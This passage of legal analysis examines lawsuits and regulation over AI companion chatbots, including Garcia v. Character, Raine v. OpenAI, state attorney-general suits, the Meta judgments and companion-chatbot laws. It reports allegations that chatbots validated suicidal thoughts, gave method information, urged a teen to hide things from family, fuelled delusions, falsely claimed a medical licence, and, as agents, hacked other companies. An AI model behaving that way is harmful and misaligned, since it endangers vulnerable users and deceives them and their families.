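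Conway permanently dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present. Garcia also alleged a breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let that claim proceed, partly because neither side had properly argued whether the law covered the messages.

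The treatment of Google was more surprising, because Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot by the two founders, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders then left to start Character. Google later supplied Character with computing power, and in August 2024 Character announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character's model and rehired the founders.

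The district court held that these allegations could support two theories against Google. First, Google could be liable as a component maker if it had contributed technology to Character's model and substantially participated in building it into the app. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. Second, Google could be liable for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Google's own research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew, and it had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character's needs. If other judges follow this reasoning, a large company that supplies and funds a risky start-up risks being sued along with it, but an ordinary cloud provider with no such knowledge would be much safer.

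The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Garcia replied that they had controlled Character so completely that the court should disregard the separation between them and the company. Conway postponed the question, giving Garcia time to gather evidence and letting the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Her order therefore did not decide whether founders are personally liable for a chatbot's messages.

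The case never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again on the same claims. According to Moen, the terms are not on the docket, and three other family suits against Character ended in the same month. A filing in the New York case described a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. Character entered bankruptcy three days before the Garcia dismissal, but the families had agreed to settle months earlier.

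### Is an app a product?

The companies' best argument is that a conversation consists of words, which product liability was never meant to cover. If an upsetting reply is a defect, it is hard to see why an upsetting novel is not one too. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and expression as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games.

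Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the app itself, not the ideas it expresses. They argue that a company, like a carmaker, designs one product, sells it to millions of people and is the only party that can make it safer. A Florida trial court had already treated Lyft's app as a product in a case about a distracted driver, and a federal court in California had allowed some product liability claims over social media features.

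The district court treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It classed missing age checks, missing reporting tools and humanlike mannerisms as alleged design defects. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves might have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made them possible.

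This distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to the model itself. Training that rewards agreement is a design decision, but its effects appear only in what the chatbot says. If the chatbot sends a message endorsing despair, a plaintiff can blame defective training, while the company can call the message expression. Conway did not have to choose between these views, because some of the alleged defects were plainly features of the app. A later judge could follow her ruling and still reject a claim that a model was too agreeable.

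### Are its replies protected speech?

If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment could defeat even a well-proven claim. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, presents Character's argument sympathetically. Courts have often dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a suicide or killing, unless the speech fell into an unprotected category such as incitement. Character also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, and that the order Garcia wanted would fundamentally change what they could read.

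The district court agreed that Character could assert its users' rights, comparing the company to a beer seller who had challenged a sales law on behalf of young male customers. But Conway found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app to video games without showing that the two were similar in relevant ways. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule out that it was speech, and the case settled before she could return to the question with more evidence.

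The ruling drew strong criticism. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that developers make expressive choices when they code, train and fine-tune a model, so its output carries their expression. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the decision a mistake.

FIRE's argument is persuasive for a persona that a company has carefully written, but weaker for a message that the company's own rules forbid. A company can hardly tell a jury both that it never intended the message and that the message was its chosen expression. The argument from users' rights seems better for the companies, because a reader may have a right to receive words whatever their author intended.

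Free-speech protection does not always prevent liability. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, including through words. If judges apply this distinction to chatbots, a reply that gives practical help with suicide will be harder to defend than one that sympathises with a user's despair. Claims about missing age checks are easier still for plaintiffs, because a jury can decide them without punishing the company for any particular message.

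### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, is the main reason people rarely succeed in suing a website over what its users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider, so a company has no immunity for material it helped create.

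A chatbot's maker can argue that its model only recombines other people's text in response to the user's prompts. The argument is strongest for Character.AI, because users created many of its characters. If one user created a cruel character that hurt another user, the company would look somewhat like a forum hosting a cruel post.

Plaintiffs reply that the model composes sentences that no user submitted. Garcia's complaint acknowledged that users' instructions influenced custom characters, but alleged that the characters relied mainly on Character's own programming and training data. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content an AI system generates, though his remark was not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

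The defence also fits poorly with FIRE's argument about free speech, because a company that calls a reply its own expression comes close to admitting that it is the content provider. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that the immunity did not cover recommendations that counted as TikTok's own speech. Character partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

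On balance, plaintiffs have the better argument when the model wrote the harmful words, but their argument is weaker when the chatbot repeated a web page or a character description the user wrote. The Garcia order does not rule on Section 230, so it gives other judges no guidance on this point.

### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the legal connection between an earlier wrong and the death. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless the defendant has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that Character had no physical custody of her son, and the district court found no legal authority for her argument that control over the app could substitute for custody.

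Conway found a duty on a different basis. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take reasonable precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risks when they released the app. Finding a duty did not establish that the app had caused Sewell's death.

The strongest argument for plaintiffs is that a company cannot call a suicide an unforeseeable break in causation when the risk of suicide is what made its product dangerous. Companies now build systems to detect suicidal messages, so they will struggle to claim that they never considered the possibility. Many states also allow liability when a defendant's wrongdoing leaves someone mentally unable to resist an impulse to suicide. Courts have occasionally found words alone sufficient for liability, even in criminal cases. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the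 manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, mainly through messages and calls.

It is hard to prove that a companion's messages caused a death, because people in crisis often have an illness, a loss or earlier suicidal thoughts, and some would have died without ever using a chatbot. In cases about toxic chemicals, courts sometimes rely on relative risk, the risk for exposed people divided by the risk for similar unexposed people. If the relative risk is R, exposure explains roughly (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people, which is more than half only when R is above 2. No study has measured R for companions.

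Plaintiffs can instead use evidence about the individual. Chatbot cases are unusual because a transcript may record months of conversation, including what the person was thinking and how the chatbot responded. California also requires only that the defendant's wrongful conduct was a substantial factor in the death, not the sole cause, so earlier risk factors may weaken a claim without defeating it.

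### Raine v. OpenAI

The leading case concerns a general assistant. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months came to treat it as his closest confidant. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. When he said he felt close to his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". It also allegedly urged him to hide from his family something that might have alerted them.

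The Raines claim design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also bring claims for unfair business practices, wrongful death and survival. They are suing three OpenAI companies, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees and investors they have not yet identified. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

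The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* is written to fall on the design side of Conway's distinction. The Raines blame GPT-4o's memory, human mannerisms, sycophancy and habit of prolonging conversations, which they allege OpenAI intended to create dependence. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model in May 2024, and that its systems tracked Adam's decline without stopping the conversations. If the evidence supports that last allegation, it will be important because it would mean OpenAI had both a warning and a chance to act.

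In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it.

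The risk factors are relevant to causation, although they could also support the argument that Adam needed more protection. The 100 referrals could also help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had a safeguard that often worked as designed, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued. The complaint accepts that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, but alleges that they were perfunctory and came alongside harmful information. A jury would need to see the messages in order, because a referral that ends a dangerous exchange is much stronger evidence of a working safeguard than one followed by the help the user had asked for.

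### Other private suits

Most of the later suits also concern suicide or delusions. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, counted seven new product-liability actions against OpenAI in one month. The plaintiffs say some of the users had no earlier mental health problems, which, if true, would deprive OpenAI of one of its main arguments in Raine. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The coordination order (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026) covers Raine. It also paused challenges to the complaints, which helps explain why the California cases had produced no equivalent of the Garcia ruling.

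Three more suits followed in October 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly persuaded him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The other two plaintiffs are recovering from psychosis that they allege ChatGPT induced. Because they survived, the court does not have to decide in their cases whether a suicide broke the chain of causation, but they must still prove that the chatbot made them ill.

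A second group of suits concerns harm to other people. In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that he was already unstable when he encountered a new version of ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment". His estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his belief that his mother was trying to kill him.

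OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's case because it was so similar to the state case. He refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that a design might encourage violence towards others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. The procedural ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault, but it means a company can have to defend itself in two courts at once over the same deaths.

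A woman whose husband was killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Causation is harder for her to prove than for Garcia, because another adult's deliberate crime comes between the chatbot and the death.

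Some plaintiffs mainly want a court order rather than money. A woman in California alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account blocked for about three weeks, until a further hearing. A plaintiff can obtain such an order within days, without a finding of liability.

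Google faces a similar claim over its chatbot Gemini from Joel Gavalas, who sued in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. OpenAI's defence in Raine is much the same, so a ruling on the value of repeated referrals would matter to both companies.

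Other suits have little to do with companionship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts five new private complaints in one week of October, alongside eight suits by states.

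In November 2026, it was still unclear whether a company could be held liable for what its companion says. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Why undecided cases are still expensive

Defending a lawsuit can be very expensive for a company, whatever the outcome. Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal emails, test results and chat records, and can question executives under oath. The company pays its own lawyers throughout, and in most American cases it cannot recover their fees even if it wins.

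This makes settlement attractive even to a defendant that expects to win. If p is the chance of losing, D the likely damages and C the remaining legal costs, a company that cares only about money should pay up to pD + C to settle. For example, with a 10% chance of losing $20 million and $3 million in remaining legal costs, it should pay up to $5 million. These figures are invented, and the Character settlements are confidential. A company may pay more to keep its documents private, or less if it fears that a generous settlement will attract new claims.

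An early ruling can affect many other cases. Law professor Eric Goldman, who is sceptical of such suits, predicted in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the Garcia decision would lead lawyers to file more of them. He thought that early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that the litigation might overwhelm the AI industry. More suits followed, although new deaths and heavy press coverage would probably have led to some of them anyway.

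Many of the claims against OpenAI concern the same model, GPT-4o, so a jury's finding that its design was defective could strengthen every other case about it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordination of the California cases as a move from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. Coordination saves OpenAI from arguing the same points twelve times, but it lets the plaintiffs' lawyers share documents and experts.

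Garcia's case settled without a final ruling on speech or causation, so other companion makers cannot tell whether their defences would work. They also have no public settlement amount from which to estimate what a death claim would cost. A cautious company may plan for a bad outcome, while a company with few assets may take the risk.

### Europe's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As under American strict liability, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

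Damage includes death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user with a diagnosed disorder could claim without physical injury, but sadness at losing a companion would probably not be enough. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release and the particular needs of its intended users. Both could matter for a companion that adapts to lonely or vulnerable people.

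The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can get a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. American plaintiffs can often obtain more documents through ordinary discovery, but they have no general presumption of this kind.

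Some of the American disputes will probably recur in Europe. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product, so a maker may argue that a companion's reply is only information. That argument looks weak when the claim concerns the AI system that generated the reply. Causation is likely to be a bigger obstacle, because national courts will still have to decide when a defect caused a suicide. A company may be more likely to lose a claim in Europe but pay less, because European courts tend to award much smaller damages than American juries.

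## What can governments demand and penalise?

Governments can fine a chatbot's maker and order it to change its product, often without proving that the chatbot injured anyone in particular. In the United States, most of the pressure comes from the states. At least eleven of them sued Character.AI or OpenAI in 2026, and the suits were still at an early stage that autumn. The best guide to their possible cost is the litigation against Meta over children's safety, in which New Mexico won $942 million and nearly every other state settled for up to about $18 billion in total. The laws written for companion chatbots require disclosures and crisis protocols, but the best-known ones carry much smaller penalties.

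### How a state's suit differs from a family's

A state attorney general can sue a chatbot company under consumer-protection statutes for unfair or deceptive business conduct, usually by claiming that the company told the public its product was safe while knowing that it was not. A legal commentator writing as theinnovationattorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that these statutes don't require proof that any specific consumer suffered harm. The state therefore avoids the argument over whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation, which a bereaved family faces because it has to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. The state's most important evidence may be the company's advertising and internal warnings rather than any one user's transcript.

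A consumer-protection suit also partly avoids the dispute over free speech. The judge in Garcia left open whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. But the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and a company's safety claims to parents look much more like advertising than fiction.

A family's damages depend mainly on what the family lost, while a state can seek a fixed penalty for each violation. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI seeks $2,000 per wilful violation. The two sides will fight over what counts as a violation because the total depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a court found that five misleading safety claims had led 10,000 young people in Kentucky to use the app. Counting each young person as a violation would make the penalty $20 million, while counting each claim would make it $10,000.

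A New Mexico jury applied such a rule to Meta. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jury counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, which came to $375 million. The state had to prove that the missing information affected whether young people used the platforms, but it did not have to connect any child's illness or death to the platforms.

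### From letters to lawsuits against Character.AI

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the companion makers Chai, Nomi and Luka. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) says the letter cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned of possible civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by two defence lawyers.

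A letter like this cannot force a company to act, but the company will find it harder to claim ignorance later. That matters in a state like Kentucky, where the $2,000 penalty applies only to wilful violations.

Kentucky filed the first state suit against a chatbot company on 8 January 2026. The suit, against Character Technologies and its two founders, alleges that Character.AI encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual conduct while the company described children's safety as a top priority. Some of the characters were from programmes for small children, such as *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*. Character had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a child could get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate.

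Kentucky's complaint quotes the founders to argue that they disregarded a known danger. In a 2023 interview, Noam Shazeer said that large companies worried about launching products that could say anything, and that a start-up could move faster. A jury could also hear this as an ordinary account of why people start companies, so the internal documents will probably matter more. Much of that material is still secret because Kentucky redacted what Character had marked as confidential.

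Three of Kentucky's five claims concern children's data and privacy, and another is for the profits Character made from minors' data and subscriptions. These claims would survive even if a court decided every message was protected speech. They also cover conduct that a wrongful-death suit would barely address, such as using children's conversations to train the model.

Pennsylvania sued Character AI in May 2026 on a narrower theory that did not require an injured user. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that the state's investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He posed as a patient with depression. According to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026), a character called "Emilie" allegedly told him that she was licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom. The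 Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026) argues that this violates its Medical Practice Act, which forbids any person or entity from posing as a licensed medical professional. The state asked the court to stop the practice.

Character replied that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. It also said that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer and that it adds further warnings against relying on characters for professional advice, according to News From The States. That answer is reasonable for an obviously fictional character, such as a wizard, but weaker for one that claims a licence in the user's own state, because the claim contradicts the disclaimer. A court would have to decide whether an ordinary user would believe the character or the disclaimer, and whether a licensing law covers a fictional doctor.

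Character's bankruptcy in October does not automatically end these suits. American law generally lets a state keep enforcing its consumer and licensing laws against a bankrupt company, but the state must collect any money through the bankruptcy process. An order to change the product may therefore matter more than the penalties.

### Nine states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to families as safe and reliable when the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and addicted minors to a tool that "feigns human compassion". It also alleges that tens of thousands of users in Florida are under 13.

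According to PPC Land, Florida's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as deceptive practices, and the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. At that rate, penalties for the 10,000 users in the Kentucky example would total $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The complaint states that it makes no federal claim, probably to keep the case in a Florida court. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation.

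On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Democratic states may follow, since 42 states led by New York are investigating the company.

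The suits concern AI agents that hacked into other companies as well as emotional harm, so OpenAI could not escape all of the litigation just by making ChatGPT colder. The suits also ask courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A judge may well find the claims about teenagers easier to handle than that request.

OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls, break reminders and, since August 2026, a separate ChatGPT for Teens. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with an average this low, a small group could still be spending hours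 a day on ChatGPT, and the lawsuits are about that group.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the teen version. If so, OpenAI has a good argument against a court order requiring changes it has already made. But later changes do not cancel penalties for earlier deception. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

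*Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that OpenAI will also argue that its outputs are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app. Meta made similar arguments in New Mexico, with little success.

### Why the Meta cases matter

After the jury in the New Mexico case set the penalties in March 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the health or safety of a whole community. On 6 August he ruled that it had and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the state's proposed plan from fifteen years to five and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared the responsibility.

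Biedscheid's reasoning on causation could help the states suing OpenAI, especially Florida, which also alleges a public nuisance. He agreed with Meta that poverty, family problems and many other things damage teenagers' mental health, but held that Meta was liable if it had contributed substantially to the harm. He compared the state's teenagers to an unusually fragile accident victim, whom a defendant must compensate even if a healthier person would have escaped serious injury. On this view, evidence that a ChatGPT user was already unwell would not be a complete defence.

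Meta also relied on Section 230. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court held that the statute did not block the nuisance claim, because the state was challenging the design of the platforms and not the posts on them. A chatbot's maker would usually have a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta, since its own model writes the replies.

The judgment covers companions directly, though only in three paragraphs. An expert had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. He was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people had not used the chatbots as intended, and considered this misuse reasonably expected, given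 how much evidence Meta itself had presented about teenagers evading its safety tools. Other judges could apply the same reasoning to any company that blames its users for a harmful conversation.

The decision is a limited precedent because a trial court's rulings do not bind other judges and the evidence was mostly about notifications, recommendations and contact between children and predators. The paragraphs on chatbots do not discuss the First Amendment, which gives Meta an obvious argument on appeal. PBS reports that Meta plans to appeal, that the safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. The five-year compliance period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

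The larger settlement came on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in California. Press reports sometimes mention the $942 million and the $18 billion together, but they are separate sums:

| Amount | Recipient | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| $375 million | New Mexico | The jury's civil penalties |
| $567 million | New Mexico | The fund ordered by the judge |
| $12.19 billion | 47 states, Washington DC and three territories | Required payments over ten years |
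| About $4.9 billion | The same group | Further payments if other platforms accept similar terms |
| Over $1 billion | Texas | A separate settlement |

The first two rows add up to $942 million, matching the total in the state's case briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The other three add up to roughly $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives the maximum for the main group as $17.1 billion, which agrees with the "up to $17 billion" the California Attorney General announced. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives the required part. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts the guaranteed amount at about $12.7 billion, probably because it includes some of the money for Texas. New Mexico and Florida are outside the settlement,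 according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, so no money is counted twice. The main deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

These amounts affect large and small companies very differently. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, as WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* reports, so the New Mexico judgment cost it less than six days' profit. Its shares fell less than half a percent. The full $18 billion, spread over ten years, would take about 3% of that profit a year. Even a tenth of the New Mexico sum could bankrupt a small companion company, although the state might then collect very little.

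### Laws written for companions

Consumer-protection suits rely on broad statutes that most states passed decades ago, but California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets specific duties for operators of companion chatbots. They must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a protocol to prevent messages that encourage suicide or self-harm, and publish its details on their websites. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and protocols.

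The duties are stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never learns its users' ages therefore has fewer obligations. Colorado and Georgia partly close this gap by requiring age estimation.

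SB 243 also lets injured people sue, but a harmful message does not automatically violate the law. The law requires operators to have a protocol, so an operator with a good one might comply even if its chatbot still sends a harmful reply. But compliance does not protect the operator from other claims, because the statute expressly preserves duties under other laws. A family in California could still sue over a defective design.

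New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companion operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to about $5.5 million, whether the app had a thousand users or a hundred million. This is a serious threat to a small start-up but a minor expense for OpenAI or Google. California's penalties grow with the number of injured users, so they are a greater threat to large companies.

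The twelve state companion laws differ mainly in which chatbots they cover, whether operators must estimate users' ages, and who can sue. A notice and a working crisis system are enough to meet most of the requirements the laws share, so the laws give operators little reason to abandon companion chatbots. But they make it harder for a company to argue that a user's suicide was unforeseeable.

### Federal, Italian and Chinese action

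Federal rules are less developed. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, earn money from them and limit their effects on children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry could end in a report, enforcement or nothing. In May 2026, the defence lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government described federal enforcement as still "looming".

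The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would go much further than the state laws. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification for every user, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Some in Congress have wanted to restrict state AI laws instead, and 36 attorneys general wrote in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on them. Depending on its wording, a moratorium could block laws such as SB 243 but leave general consumer-protection law in place.

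Italy acted earlier than any American state, using privacy law. Its data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, two years before the €5 million fine. The fine could have been much larger, since European data-protection law allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had used personal data to train its model. Privacy law suits regulators because they can penalise a company for lacking an age check or a legal basis for processing data, without having to judge whether a conversation was harmful. This also means that a companion could satisfy the privacy rules and still send dangerous messages.

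China's internet regulator proposed the most intrusive rules in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and remind anyone who had used the service continuously for two hours to take a break. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to pass a security assessment. The final measures may differ, but the draft treats emotional dependence itself as the danger and so goes much further than the American state laws, which mostly require warnings and emergency help.

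### Speech, privacy and adult choice

Critics of these laws can point to a strong free-speech precedent. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights too. A ban on romantic conversations with a chatbot also restricts what a teenager may read. Supporters can cite a 2025 decision in which the same court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages, even though the law burdened adults. That decision helps them defend restrictions on sexually explicit role-play, but it is much less useful for defending a ban on an affectionate, non-sexual companion.

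Disclosure rules are easier to defend because American courts tend to accept requirements to state plain facts about a product, and "this is an AI" is a plain fact. Crisis protocols are somewhere in between because they require the company to have a process, but the purpose of that process is to change what the chatbot says.

Judges may also limit remedies to avoid a constitutional problem. Biedscheid thought infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations contributed to compulsive use, but declined to restrict them, partly because that would affect how Meta presents content. He did limit notifications and the time minors could spend on the platforms. A court that followed his approach might be more willing to order a chatbot's maker to add breaks than to retrain the model to be less warm.

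The privacy objection to age checks is that a company must learn which users are children to protect them, and this can require every adult to hand over an identity document or a face scan. In the New Mexico case, Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe, but concluded that the federal children's privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to request children's personal data, even to check their ages. Young teenagers also often have no identity documents. He rejected New Mexico's suggestions as unreasonable, including one to have children appear before a judge to establish their age.

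He settled for a compromise that Meta had proposed, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must improve its software for predicting age from users' behaviour, treat users of uncertain age as minors until they prove otherwise, and let people appeal. Companion apps could do something similar, but they would then be using intimate conversations as evidence of age. An adult who writes like a teenager would have to prove their age to keep a relationship that matters to them. People may also confide less if they expect a system that detects suicidal messages to alert someone.

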